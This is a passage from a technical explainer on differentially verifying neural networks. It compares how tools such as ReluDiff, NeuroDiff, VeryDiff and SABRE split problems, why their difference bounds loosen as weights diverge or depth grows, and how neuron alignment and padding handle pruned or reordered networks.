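The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from zonotopes. Paulsen, Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of their own changes by comparing NeuroDiff with ReluDiff+, but Teuber and colleagues didn't run a comparable test with NeuroDiff's bounds inside VeryDiff. The two programs also differ in how they choose splits, search for counterexamples and carry out computations, and any of these differences could account for part of the speedup. The median speedup is much larger on ACAS Xu, where verification relies mostly on splitting, which suggests that the choice of splits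 and the speed of each pass matter a good deal.

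## Splitting the problem when the bound is too loose

When a single pass gives a bound exceeding ε, ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff split the input region into smaller boxes and bound the difference on each one.

Smaller boxes help in two ways. Each network input varies less, so every expression written in terms of those inputs has a narrower range. Some unstable neurons also become stable, because their pre-activation values keep one sign throughout the smaller box.

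The one-input example with f(x) = max(0, 2.1x), f'(x) = max(0, 2x) and x in [−1, 1] shows the second effect. Over the whole region, both neurons are unstable, and ReluDiff bounds the difference by [−0.1, 0.1]. If we split the region at x = 0, both outputs are 0 on the left half, so the difference is 0. On the right half, both neurons pass their inputs on, so the difference is −0.1x, which lies in [−0.1, 0]. Together the two halves give [−0.1, 0], the true range.

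### The loop

The tools keep a list of unproved boxes, which at first contains only the whole region. They bound the difference over each box and remove the box from the list if the bound is within ε. If the bound is too loose, they test sample inputs from the box, and if none violates the property, they replace the box with its two halves.

Once the list is empty, the tool has proved ε-equivalence for the whole region, because every input lies in some proved box. A single violation disproves equivalence. If time runs out first, the problem stays undecided, but the proofs for the finished boxes remain valid.

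This is a form of branch and bound, a standard method in neural network verification. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines it more generally, so that a subproblem can restrict the signs of chosen neurons as well as the inputs.

### Choosing the input to split

ReluDiff halves the range of one input at a time, and splitting the wrong input may not tighten the bound. Paulsen and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(0, 5x₁) + max(0, 2x₂) − max(0, x₂), where x₁ lies in [1, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Interval analysis gives [4, 17]. Halving the range of x₁ gives [4, 12] and [9, 17], which together still cover [4, 17]. Halving the range of x₂ fixes the signs of both unstable neurons in each half and narrows the result to [5, 16].

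ReluVal, the single-network verifier, splits the range of the input with the most influence on the output. It measures influence by multiplying the width of each input's range by the largest absolute slope the output can have with respect to that input. But an input can strongly influence both networks and hardly affect their difference, so ReluDiff uses the slope of f' − f instead.

ReluDiff finds the slopes by working backward from the output through each network, multiplying by the weights. A neuron that is on passes the slope back unchanged, and one that is off makes it 0. At an unstable neuron, ReluDiff widens the range of slopes to include 0. It then subtracts the ranges for f from those for f'.

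In the paper's example, x₁ lies in [0, 1.5] and x₂ in [−0.5, 0.5]:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of f | 1.1 | [−0.5, 0] |
| Slope of f' | 1.2 | [−1, 0] |
| Slope of f' − f | 0.1 | [−1, 0.5] |
| Score from the slope of f | 1.65 | 0.5 |
| Score from the slope of f' − f | 0.15 | 1 |

(Paulsen and colleagues subtract in the other order here, so they print the slopes of the difference as [−0.1, −0.1] and [−0.5, 1]. The scores in the last row use the largest absolute slope, which is the same in either order.)

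ReluVal's rule would split x₁, and ReluDiff's rule splits x₂. Splitting x₂ is better for the simplest networks with these slopes, f = 1.1x₁ − max(0, 0.5x₂) and f' = 1.2x₁ − max(0, x₂). ReluDiff's first pass bounds their difference by [−0.25, 0.4]. Halving the range of x₁ gives [−0.25, 0.325] and [−0.175, 0.4], so the overall bound does not improve. Halving the range of x₂ gives an overall bound of [−0.25, 0.15], which is the true range.

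The rule is still a heuristic, because a slope measures how fast the difference changes, not how much of the bound is error. In the single-function example above, the slope-based score is 10 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, so the rule would split x₁, even though that split doesn't help.

ReluDiff also bounds the two networks' slopes separately and subtracts them, which its forward pass avoids doing. In the two-input example, the unstable neurons in f and f' always switch on together, so the slope of the difference with respect to x₂ is either 0 or −0.5. ReluDiff computes a range of [−1, 0.5], which is three times as wide as [−0.5, 0]. A loose score can lead to a poor choice of split, but it doesn't affect the soundness of the proof.

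### How many pieces the tools needed

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits, and the reduction compounds because each extra level of splitting can double the number of pieces. Paulsen and colleagues measured this on the input region of ACAS Xu property 4, where ReluDiff finished all 42 networks in 47 seconds while ReluVal took more than six hours.

| | ReluDiff | ReluVal |
|---|---|---|
| Average depth at which a piece was proved | about 14 | about 29 |
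| Pieces | 66 thousand | over 66 million |

Fifteen extra levels could have produced about 33,000 times as many pieces. The actual ratio was about 1,000, because a tool stops splitting the parts it has already proved.

ReluVal took about 470 times as long as ReluDiff in total, so ReluDiff spent roughly twice as long on each piece. This is consistent with the number of matrix products in each pass, which roughly doubles when ReluDiff tracks the difference.

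Teuber and colleagues report a similar trade-off in an experiment with VeryDiff on networks that classify particle jets from CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The property to prove was that the modified network chooses the same class as the original whenever the original is at least 90% confident. With the difference zonotope, VeryDiff proved this for one pair of networks in five minutes. Without it, each pass was again about twice as fast, and VeryDiff made four times as many splits in ten minutes, but it proved the property on only 19% of the input space.

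### VeryDiff's influence estimate

VeryDiff also splits one input at a time, but its score accounts for unstable neurons. Splitting an input can narrow the output's range directly, through the input's own term in the zonotope, and indirectly, by narrowing the ranges of unstable neurons and so reducing their errors. A zonotope does not record the indirect effect, because an error variable does not show which inputs caused the error.

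VeryDiff therefore stores this information separately. Let gᵢ be the weight of input i's variable in an expression, and let aₖ be the weight of error variable k. The influence of input i on the expression is

|gᵢ| + Σₖ |aₖ| · Dₖᵢ.

Dₖᵢ is the influence of input i on the unstable neuron that created error k. It is computed earlier by applying the same formula to the expression for that neuron's input.

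In the small network of Athavale and colleagues, the output is 1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃. The error variable e₃ comes from the neuron with input 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂, so each input has an influence of 0.5 on it. The scores are then

- x₁: 0.75 + 0.25 · 0.5 = 0.875
- x₂: 0.25 + 0.25 · 0.5 = 0.375.

For each input, VeryDiff adds up these scores over all outputs of both networks and multiplies the total by the width of the input's range. It then splits the input with the highest result.

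VeryDiff calculates the scores from the zonotopes for f and f', not the difference zonotope. Its choice of which input to split therefore depends on how much each input affects the individual networks, an approach that Paulsen and colleagues argued against. In their two-input example, VeryDiff's scores are about 1.7 for x₁ and 0.45 for x₂ even before it multiplies them by width, so it would split the wrong input.

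VeryDiff still proved more problems than NeuroDiff, so the rule can't hurt it much on those benchmarks. Teuber and colleagues say that the rule worked better than simpler ones in preliminary experiments, and they leave a detailed study of splitting strategies to future work. An obvious strategy to test is applying the same formula to the difference zonotope.

### When there are hundreds of inputs

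Halving the range of every input once gives 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs. For an MNIST problem with 15 free pixels, it gives 32,768. If all 784 pixels vary, the number is 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶.

A tool doesn't have to halve every input's range, but each cut narrows the bound less when there are more inputs. Suppose all inputs contribute equally to the width of the bound and the cuts don't make any neurons stable. Halving one of five ranges then narrows the bound by 10%, while halving one of 784 narrows it by about 0.06%. If the first bound is 10% above ε, halving one range is enough with five inputs. With 784 inputs, every box needs about 143 of its ranges halved, which produces about 10⁴³ boxes.

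Real networks are less uniform than this, and some cuts do stabilize neurons. But the estimate helps explain why, on problems where all pixels vary, ReluDiff and NeuroDiff tended to find a proof quickly or not at all.

### Splitting on the signs of neurons

A verifier can split on an unstable neuron instead of cutting the input region. It considers one case where the neuron's input is at least 0 and another where it is at most 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so this neuron no longer needs an approximation. The number of possible splits depends on how many neurons are unstable, and only indirectly on the number of inputs.

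Neuron splitting can also be complete, meaning that it eventually settles every problem. As *Learning to Split* (2025) explains, once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the whole network is a linear expression plus a constant. The difference between two such networks has the same form, so a linear program can find its exact maximum and minimum.

VeryDiff splits only along the input axes, so Teuber and colleagues do not guarantee completeness. For example, the input to the neuron max(0, x₁ − x₂) changes sign along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, so no axis-aligned split can follow it. If a tool divides the unit square into k × k smaller squares, the diagonal passes through the middle of k of them, and the neuron is unstable in each. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/k but never reaches zero. Splitting on the sign of the neuron's input cuts along the diagonal and removes the error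 in one step.

In theory, however, splitting can go on forever only when the largest difference between f and f' is exactly ε, provided the tool keeps splitting every input that matters. Paulsen and colleagues cite a result from the work on ReluVal that finitely many input splits can make interval analysis of a ReLU network as accurate as desired, so if the largest difference is below ε, enough splits will prove it. If the largest difference is above ε, the difference exceeds ε throughout some small neighbourhood, and sampling ever smaller boxes will eventually find a violation. In practice, the number of boxes is a much more serious limit.

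The number of cases can also grow exponentially with neuron splitting. Two ACAS Xu networks together have 600 hidden neurons, so there are up to 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations of signs. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes two ways verifiers keep the search manageable. They recompute the bounds after each split, which often rules out cases, and they use heuristics to choose which neuron to split next.

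Fixing the sign of a neuron in f does not fix the sign of its counterpart in f'. The signs rarely disagree when the networks are close, because the paired neurons' inputs n and n' can have opposite signs only where |n| is at most |d|, where d is the difference between the inputs. Once the original neuron is known to be on, the tool can compute the difference after the ReLU, z, using the tighter identity z = max(−n, d).

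### Splitting on the sign of a difference

In August 2026, Fukuda and colleagues published SABRE, a branch-and-bound tool that splits on d itself. SABRE compares two runs of one network on slightly different inputs, so d is the difference between a neuron's inputs in the two runs, but the bounds at each ReLU are the same as for two networks. It builds on an earlier tool, RaVeN, which encloses z between the same two sloped lines as NeuroDiff when both neurons are unstable and d can have either sign.

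SABRE considers the cases d ≥ 0 and d ≤ 0 separately, where 0 ≤ z ≤ d and d ≤ z ≤ 0 respectively. Both ranges have straight edges, so SABRE can represent them exactly, without the slack the sloped lines add. If d ranges over [−0.1, 0.1], the split halves the area the bounds enclose.

But knowing the sign of every d does not determine z, because an unstable pair can still produce any value between 0 and d. SABRE is therefore incomplete. Fukuda and colleagues accept this because they expect a split on d to tighten the output bound more than a split on one neuron. In their small example, splitting on a neuron bounds the output difference within [−0.15, 0.15], and splitting on d bounds it within [−0.067, 0.15].

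For each subproblem, SABRE solves linear programs for the smallest and largest output difference, with the chosen signs as extra constraints. If the result exceeds the tolerance, SABRE runs the network on the pair of inputs that the linear program returned. If that pair doesn't violate the property, SABRE splits again.

Solving a linear program for every possible split would take too long, so SABRE estimates the gain from the dual problem. Every linear program has a dual, whose variables measure how much each constraint affects the optimum. SABRE computes values for them in one backward pass from the output to the inputs. The resulting bound is a sum of terms that belong to individual neurons and differences, and the estimated gain from a split is the change in the terms that it affects. For a pair of unstable neurons with d in [l, u], a main part of the gain is

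|B| · (−lu)/(u − l),

where B is the dual variable that measures how strongly the output bound depends on z. The second factor is the height of the upper line at d = 0, where it lies furthest above max(0, d). SABRE thus favours differences with loose bounds that matter to the output. The method extends an existing one for single networks, and each estimate takes constant time.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, using networks for ACAS Xu, MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and GTSRB (traffic signs). They ran RaVeN first, then ran the splitting methods on the problems it left unsolved. In the table, the column for individual neurons shows results for a version that uses the same dual problem as SABRE but splits on single neurons.

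| Benchmark | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Further problems: SABRE | Further problems: random choice of d | Further problems: individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 44 | 9 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 44 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 11 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 8 | 31 |
| GTSRB | 117 | 9 | 33 | 9 | 23 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | 204 | 116 | 98 |

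SABRE solved about twice as many further problems as individual splitting. Another baseline, which scores neurons by analysing each run alone, solved 93. On ACAS Xu and both MNIST networks, even a random choice of d did better than a careful choice of neuron, so the kind of split accounts for much of the gain there. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the random choice did badly, and most of the gain came from the dual estimate.

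SABRE's lead over individual splitting also changed with the number of unstable ReLUs. In a separate test on 45 problems, Fukuda and colleagues allowed different shares of the inputs to vary. When one eighth of the inputs varied, about 17 of the 2,068 ReLUs were unstable, and SABRE solved 41 problems while individual splitting solved 40. When half varied, about 83 were unstable, and SABRE solved 35 while individual splitting solved 18. When all varied, about 406 were unstable, and SABRE solved 24 while individual splitting solved 17.

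The exception is CIFAR-10, where individual splitting solved 16 problems and SABRE solved 5 when the two inputs could differ by at most 1/256 in each pixel value. At 3/256, individual splitting solved 4 and SABRE solved 8. Fukuda and colleagues conclude that splitting on d is less effective when the differences are small, and they note that the CIFAR-10 network has many more unstable neurons than the others.

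This exception matters for comparing two versions of a network, where the differences are small by design. Changing the weights also adds a new difference at every layer. That difference depends on the neurons' own values, and splitting on the sign of d does little to narrow those values. SABRE's results therefore may not carry over to pruned or quantized networks, since Fukuda and colleagues did not test it on them. They suggest combining both kinds of split in future work.

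The SABRE paper also does not compare SABRE with input splitting, which works well on ACAS Xu. In the reported results, input splitting used more subproblems but spent much less time on each. SABRE needed an average of 116 subproblems for each additional ACAS Xu problem it solved, at roughly 0.7 seconds per subproblem. ReluDiff, which splits the input, used about 1,600 boxes per network on property 4 and took less than a millisecond per box with up to 10 threads.

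## How the advantage shrinks as the networks diverge

Difference bounds are narrow because the weight changes are small. As the changes grow, the difference bounds widen until they are only slightly narrower than those from bounding each network separately. How soon this happens depends on quantities that appear in a simple bound for the whole network.

### A bound for the whole network

In each layer, the difference before the ReLU is W'd + (W' − W)h + (b' − b), and the ReLU never enlarges it. Taking absolute values gives

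|d⁽ⁱ⁾| ≤ |W'⁽ⁱ⁾| |d⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾| + c⁽ⁱ⁾, where c⁽ⁱ⁾ = |W'⁽ⁱ⁾ − W⁽ⁱ⁾| a⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + |b'⁽ⁱ⁾ − b⁽ⁱ⁾|.

Bars around a matrix or vector replace every entry with its absolute value. The vector d⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the differences after layer i, and a⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ holds the largest absolute value that each neuron of the previous layer can take in f. So c⁽ⁱ⁾ is the largest new difference that layer i can add.

The networks receive the same input, so |d⁽¹⁾| is at most c⁽¹⁾, and |d⁽²⁾| is at most |W'⁽²⁾|c⁽¹⁾ + c⁽²⁾. Continuing to the last layer, L, gives

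|f'(x) − f(x)| ≤ Σᵢ |W'⁽ᴸ⁾| · … · |W'⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾| c⁽ⁱ⁾.

The bound multiplies each layer's weight change by the size of the activations entering that layer, then by the absolute weights of all later layers, and adds up the results.

NeuroDiff's two-input example, with both inputs in [−2, 2], can be checked by hand. In the first layer, c⁽¹⁾ is (0.4, 0.2), which the second layer's rounded weights turn into (1.0, 0.6). The first layer's neurons can reach 7.6 and 4.2 in f, so the second layer's own weight changes add at most (0.76, 1.18). The output weights are 1 and −1 in both networks, so the total is (1.0 + 0.6) + (0.76 + 1.18) = 3.54. The resulting interval [−3.54, 3.54] is a little wider than ReluDiff's [−3.11, 2.56] and about six times narrower than the interval from bounding the two networks separately with Neurify.

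The bound is zero when the two networks have the same weights and biases, and it is nearly proportional to the differences when they are small. Moving each weight halfway to its rounded value would lower the bound in this example to about 1.78. The bound also grows with the input region, because larger inputs produce larger activations. If the networks have no biases, doubling every input range around zero doubles the bound.

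The bound can grow exponentially with depth. Suppose each neuron has 50 incoming weights of size 0.1. Their absolute values sum to 5, so each later layer can multiply an earlier difference by 5, and five layers can multiply it by 3,125. The actual difference may not grow at all. If the 50 incoming differences are equally large and have unrelated signs, they partly cancel, and their weighted sum is typically about 0.7 times as large as one of them. Symbolic bounds and zonotopes preserve some of this cancellation, so real tools usually give tighter bounds than this formula.

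### How the gain depends on weight change and depth

Separate bounds also grow exponentially with depth, so the growth alone doesn't remove the advantage of tracking differences. The two methods have to be compared on the same networks.

Assume that there are no biases, that no input exceeds B in absolute value, and that the absolute incoming weights of each neuron in f sum to at most s. If every weight changes by at most a fraction r of its value, the bound above becomes

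((1 + r)ᴸ − 1) · sᴸB.

The same crude method applied to f alone gives sᴸB, and applied to f' it gives (1 + r)ᴸsᴸB. Separate bounding adds the two. Dividing this sum by the difference bound gives the gain:

((1 + r)ᴸ + 1) / ((1 + r)ᴸ − 1).

The factor sᴸB has cancelled. While Lr is small, the gain is about 2/(Lr), so doubling either the relative weight change or the number of layers halves it. For larger changes the gain approaches 1:

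| Largest relative weight change | 2 hidden layers | 4 hidden layers | 6 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 667 | 400 | 286 |
| 5% | 13.7 | 8.2 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.02 |

These figures compare two crude bounds and don't predict what a particular tool will achieve. They show how favourable the early benchmarks were, because the 16-bit truncation that Paulsen and colleagues used belongs in the first row. Pruning changes each removed weight by 100%, but may leave the surviving weights unchanged.

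### One ReLU and a growing weight

The smallest example of this decline has one input, x in [−1, 1], and compares f(x) = max(0, x) with f'(x) = max(0, wx). Both neurons are unstable. Their pre-activations differ by d = (w − 1)x, which ranges over [−(w − 1), w − 1] when w > 1.

ReluDiff's tightened rule for two unstable neurons, from the appendix of its paper, gives

[max(lo(d), −hi(n)), min(hi(d), hi(n'))] = [−min(w − 1, 1), w − 1].

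Separate bounding gives [0, w] − [0, 1] = [−1, w].

| w | True range | Difference bound | Separate bounding | Widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | [0, 0.1] | [−0.1, 0.1] | [−1, 1.1] | 0.2 and 2.1 |
| 2 | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 2] | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] | [−1, 3] | 3 and 4 |

At w = 1.1, the separate interval is about ten times as wide as the difference bound. At w = 3, it is only a third wider. The separate interval has width w + 1 because it includes the full range of both outputs. This width hardly changes as w approaches 1, while the difference bound shrinks to zero because it depends on w − 1. Once w passes 2, the lower end of the difference bound is −hi(n) = −1, the same as in separate bounding, so the difference bound is tighter only at the upper end, by 1.

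For two unstable neurons, the rules in NeuroDiff and VeryDiff use only the range of d, so their bound here is [−(w − 1), w − 1]. At w = 3, this bound is 4 wide, no better than bounding the networks separately. At w = 5, it is 8 wide, compared with 6 for separate intervals and 7 for subtracting the two networks' zonotopes. Tracking the difference can therefore give a wider bound than analyzing each network separately if the networks differ enough.

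ReluDiff's rule can also lose to separate bounding, but only after another layer. Let the next weight be 1 in f and w in f'. The identity gives w times the bound on z plus (w − 1) · [0, 1], while separate bounding gives w · [0, w] − [0, 1]:

| w | True range | Difference bound | Separate bounding | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | [0, 0.21] | [−0.11, 0.21] | [−1, 1.21] | [−0.11, 0.21] |
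| 2 | [0, 3] | [−2, 3] | [−1, 4] | [−1, 3] |
| 3 | [0, 8] | [−3, 8] | [−1, 9] | [−1, 8] |

At w = 2 the two intervals are equally wide, and at w = 3 the difference bound is wider, with a width of 11 compared with 10. The gain at w = 1.1 has also fallen, from about 10 to about 7.

The last column shows the remedy. Both intervals are sound, so the true difference lies in both, and a tool can keep the larger of the two lower ends and the smaller of the two upper ends. The tools already compute ranges for f and f', so the subtraction costs very little. At w = 3 the intersection is narrower than either interval, because separate bounding supplies the better lower end and the difference bound the better upper end. (The version of the identity that applies the old weights to the inherited difference gives [−1, 8] directly. When the weights shrink instead of growing, the other version does better.)

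ReluDiff's tightened rule is an intersection of this kind, since −hi(n) and hi(n') are the ends of the separately computed interval. Intersecting zonotopes is harder because the result is generally not a zonotope. A tool can still intersect the numerical ranges, either at the output or before it chooses the lines for a ReLU. VeryDiff's ε-equivalence check, as Teuber and colleagues describe it, does not include this step.

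### Pruned and retrained networks

The experiments with VeryDiff cover much larger changes than 16-bit truncation. Teuber and colleagues pruned 21% or 51% of the weights in MNIST networks, then retrained the networks to regain accuracy, which may have changed every remaining weight. They tested whether the difference zonotope still helps after such changes. The tests used four modified networks and 3,200 ε-equivalence problems, with ε = 1 and the same kinds of input region as before.

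VeryDiff proved 484 of these problems with the difference zonotope and 106 without it. The zonotope also raised the number of counterexamples found from 154 to 310. Tracking differences still helped, but even then VeryDiff left about 2,400 problems undecided, three quarters of the total.

The number of proofs rose by a factor of 4.6 on the retrained networks, compared with 15 on the network with 5% of its neurons removed. That fits the expected decline, although the two sets of problems aren't matched, since the retrained set includes larger networks. But the median speedup on problems that both versions solved was higher on the retrained networks, at 5.1 compared with 0.9, so weight change is evidently not the only factor.

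The most direct evidence comes from small networks that tell apart two varieties of rice, Cammeo and Osmancik, using seven measurements from an image of a grain, such as its perimeter and its area in pixels. Three of the architectures have two hidden layers of 20, 40 or 80 neurons, and the fourth has four hidden layers of 40. Teuber and colleagues made two groups of modified networks. For the first, they removed 10 to 50% of the neurons without retraining. For the second, they removed 10 to 90% and retrained the network for five epochs, or passes through the training data. Even with 90% of the neurons gone, retraining brought accuracy back to 92 or 93%, close to the original 93%.

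The property to prove was that both networks choose the same variety whenever the original is sufficiently confident. Each problem had a 10-minute limit.

| Rice networks | Problems | Proved with the difference zonotope | Proved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned only | 640 | 236 | 200 |
| Pruned and retrained | 1,152 | 347 | 339 |

The difference zonotope increased the number of proofs by 18% for the networks that were only pruned and by about 2% for the retrained ones. One proof for the networks that were only pruned succeeded only without it. Besides the weight changes, the small number of inputs may also explain the modest gains. Splitting the input region works well with seven inputs, and the difference zonotope had also added almost no proofs on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five.

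The effect is clearer in the running times. For each problem that both versions proved, Teuber and colleagues plotted the speedup against the total absolute difference between the two networks' weights. When that total was below 20, the median speedups exceeded 100x, and some individual speedups exceeded 1,000x. The method worked best for totals below 100, and its advantage shrank above that.

The thresholds of 20 and 100 don't transfer to other networks, because the total depends on the number of weights. A total of 20 is an average change of 0.034 per weight in the smallest rice network, which has 580 weights, but only 0.003 in the network with two layers of 80 neurons, which has 7,120.

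The total also ignores where the changes are. In NeuroDiff's example, the absolute weight changes add up to 0.3 in each of the two hidden layers, yet they contribute 1.6 and 1.94 to the unrolled bound. The effect of a change in an early layer passes through more weights before the output, but a change in a later layer may be multiplied by larger activations. The unrolled bound would probably predict the benefit of differential verification better than the total does, and computing it takes little more than one pass through the network.

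Li and colleagues measured how pruning affects the size of the region that a tool can certify. Their network classifies CIFAR-10 photographs and has five layers of 2,048 neurons. They let 30 randomly chosen pixels vary and looked for the certified radius, which is the largest variation at which a proof still succeeds. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The radii below come from NeuroDiff and hold for every input in the region.

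| Pruning ratio | ε | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 |

The radius fell by a third between 1% and 5% pruning, even though the tolerance ε was five times as large. It rose between 10% and 15% pruning, with a tolerance only 20% larger. Because ε changes in every row, the table doesn't show how much of each change comes from pruning and how much from the tolerance. Li and colleagues used smaller tolerances for lightly pruned networks because they expect those networks to meet a stricter standard.

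### Depth

Teuber and colleagues measured smaller gains from the difference zonotope on networks with four hidden layers than on those with two, for both the rice and the particle-jet networks. They offer two possible explanations.

One is that deeper networks have larger total weight differences, and the rice results support this. A rice network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons has 1,960 weights, and one with four such layers has 5,160. Pruning the same share of neurons in both changes many more weights in the deeper one.

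The other explanation, which they present as a conjecture, is the wrapping effect, the accumulation of over-approximation errors from layer to layer.

Both explanations correspond to parts of the unrolled bound. A deeper network adds more terms to the sum, one for each layer with changed weights, and multiplies the early terms by more matrices. Separating the two causes would require networks of different depths with the same total weight difference. Another test would be to compare the computed bounds with the largest differences found by sampling. If the wrapping effect is the cause, the gap between them should widen with depth.

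Li and colleagues also obtained weaker results on a deeper network. They compared MNIST networks with three and four layers of 1,024 neurons, letting 15 pixels vary. When their tool, SimCert, had to certify 99.99% of the inputs in a region, the average certified radius fell from 0.032 with three layers to 0.017 with four. They suggest that the extra layer may amplify the effect of varying the inputs. SimCert propagates difference bounds much as NeuroDiff does, but they did not compare it here with bounding each network separately. The experiment therefore shows that proofs get harder with depth, but not whether the advantage of tracking differences shrinks.

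For anyone who plans to verify a compressed network later, Teuber and colleagues suggest making networks wider instead of deeper.

### When neurons are in a different order

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have very different weights. If one swaps two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights, the output does not change. *Model Merging* (2026) gives the general rule for reordering a network's layers:

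W'⁽ⁱ⁾ = P⁽ⁱ⁾W⁽ⁱ⁾(P⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾)ᵀ.

The permutation matrix P⁽ⁱ⁾ reorders the neurons of layer i, and the transpose of P⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ reorders their incoming connections to match the previous layer's new order. A layer of 50 neurons has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders.

In the small network of Athavale and colleagues, the hidden neurons compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [0, 1], and the output is their sum. When f' is an exact copy, the difference bound is [0, 0]. If f' has the same two neurons in the opposite order, the true difference is still zero, but the bound is looser. Pairing by position matches x₁ + x₂ with x₁ − x₂, so the differences before the ReLU are −2x₂ and 2x₂. ReluDiff's rules bound the differences after the ReLU by [−2, 0] and [0, 2], and the output difference by [−2, 2]. Separate bounding gives [−3, 3], so most of the advantage is gone.

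Rescaling has a similar effect. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 2 and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, but it doubles the neuron's value, which then differs greatly from that of its counterpart in the other network.

Ordinary quantization, pruning and fine-tuning cause neither problem on their own, but two networks trained independently will usually have both.

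### Aligning the neurons first

A natural remedy is to reorder the neurons of f' before verifying it. The proof remains sound because the reordered network computes the same function as f', so any bound on its difference from f also holds for f'. A poor order only makes the bound looser, so the alignment method needs no correctness guarantee.

The choice of pairing method still affects precision. Sorting the neurons of both networks by their weights or biases would be simplest, but *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a tiny change can reverse the order of two neurons with similar values. Differential verification deals with such small weight changes, so sorting could break a pairing that was already correct.

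Methods that match the two networks to each other are more robust. Activation matching runs both networks on data and pairs neurons that respond alike. Weight matching needs no data and looks for the neuron order that brings the two networks' weights closest together. Finding the best order for a deep network is NP-hard, according to *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024). The paper describes an approximate procedure that Ainsworth and colleagues proposed in 2023. The procedure visits the layers in random order. At each layer, it keeps the neuron order in the other layers fixed and solves an assignment problem, pairing the neurons to maximize their total similarity. It repeats this until no layer improves.

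Weight matching can realign a network with a shuffled copy of itself. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) reports tests on a five-layer network with random weights and on two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, with each network's neurons shuffled using five random seeds. Both weight matching and the paper's own method put every neuron back in place, and the total absolute weight difference returned to about zero. After such an alignment, a differential verifier would again start from W' − W = 0.

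Independently trained networks are much harder to compare, because there may be no way to order their neurons that makes their weights nearly equal. *Model Merging* notes that even after a good alignment, averaging two networks' weights can give a network that performs considerably worse than either, partly because their activations have different statistics. Tight difference bounds, like averaging, require corresponding neurons to behave alike, so this result suggests they would be hard to obtain for such networks.

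These alignment methods come from research on comparing and merging networks, and their benefit for differential verification is untested. A version made for verification might also order the neurons differently, because weight matching treats weight changes of the same size equally, whereas the unrolled bound counts a change more if it is multiplied by large activations or large later weights.

### Missing neurons and different architectures

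Pruning can accidentally change which neurons are paired. If a pruning program deletes the first of a layer's 50 neurons and moves the other 49 up one place, adding a row of zeros at the end restores the layer's width but leaves all 49 paired with the wrong neurons. To restore the original pairing, the row of zeros has to go where the deleted neuron was.

SimCert's padding therefore relies on a list of the removed neurons' positions. It also gives each dummy neuron the original network's weights, so W' − W is zero in every layer if the surviving weights have not changed. The networks then differ only because the removed neurons' outputs are missing, and later layers multiply that difference by the original weights. Retraining after pruning removes this simplification because it changes the surviving weights, which adds new differences.

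Padding does not help when the smaller network's neurons have no counterparts in the larger one, as is typically the case when a small network is trained from scratch to imitate a large one. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) verifies such a pair without matching any neurons. The larger network has five layers of 1,024 neurons and models the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system with three variables. The smaller network has five layers of 128 neurons and learned only from the larger network's outputs.

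The method divides the input space into boxes. On each box, it encloses the larger network between linear functions and checks whether the smaller one stays within the tolerance. If the check fails, it splits the box. The complete proof took 3,504,327 boxes. That was practical with three inputs, but the number of boxes would grow very quickly with more, so the method would be impractical for images with hundreds of varying pixels.

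For such pairs, and for networks of unequal depth, the realistic options are to split the input region into many small boxes or to give a combined network to a general verifier.

### Keeping the new network close

Developers could restrict in advance how compression or retraining changes a network, rather than verifying whatever results. The unrolled bound is an explicit function of the new weights, so training could penalize it to favour updates that make a proof more likely to succeed.

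*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) comes close to this idea. It looks for the largest box of parameter values in which every network meets a chosen requirement, such as a limit on its loss. To check a box, it takes one input at a time and propagates ranges through the network, treating the weights as ranges too. An update that stays inside the box then needs no new check. The method covers every set of weights in the box, but it estimates whether they meet the requirement from a finite sample of inputs. A differential proof of ε-equivalence instead covers one set of new weights and every input in a region.

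*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) restricts the weight change itself. Its cryptographic proofs let a developer show that an update was small, sparse or low-rank without revealing the weights. For GPT-2, a proof covering 73 blocks of parameters is 1.7 megabytes and takes about 10 milliseconds to check.

Such a proof does not directly bound the change in the outputs. If the output changes by at most K for each unit of change in the weights, a weight change of norm at most η can move the output by at most Kη. According to the paper, this limit can be far larger than the actual change in output, because K has to cover the direction of weight change that affects the output most. A differential verifier avoids this source of overestimation because it uses the actual weight change, but it needs both sets of weights.

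## Difference bounds and the predicted class

A classifier's users usually act on the highest-scoring class and ignore the scores. Two networks are top-1 equivalent on a region if they choose the same class for every input in it. Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, like deciding ε-equivalence.

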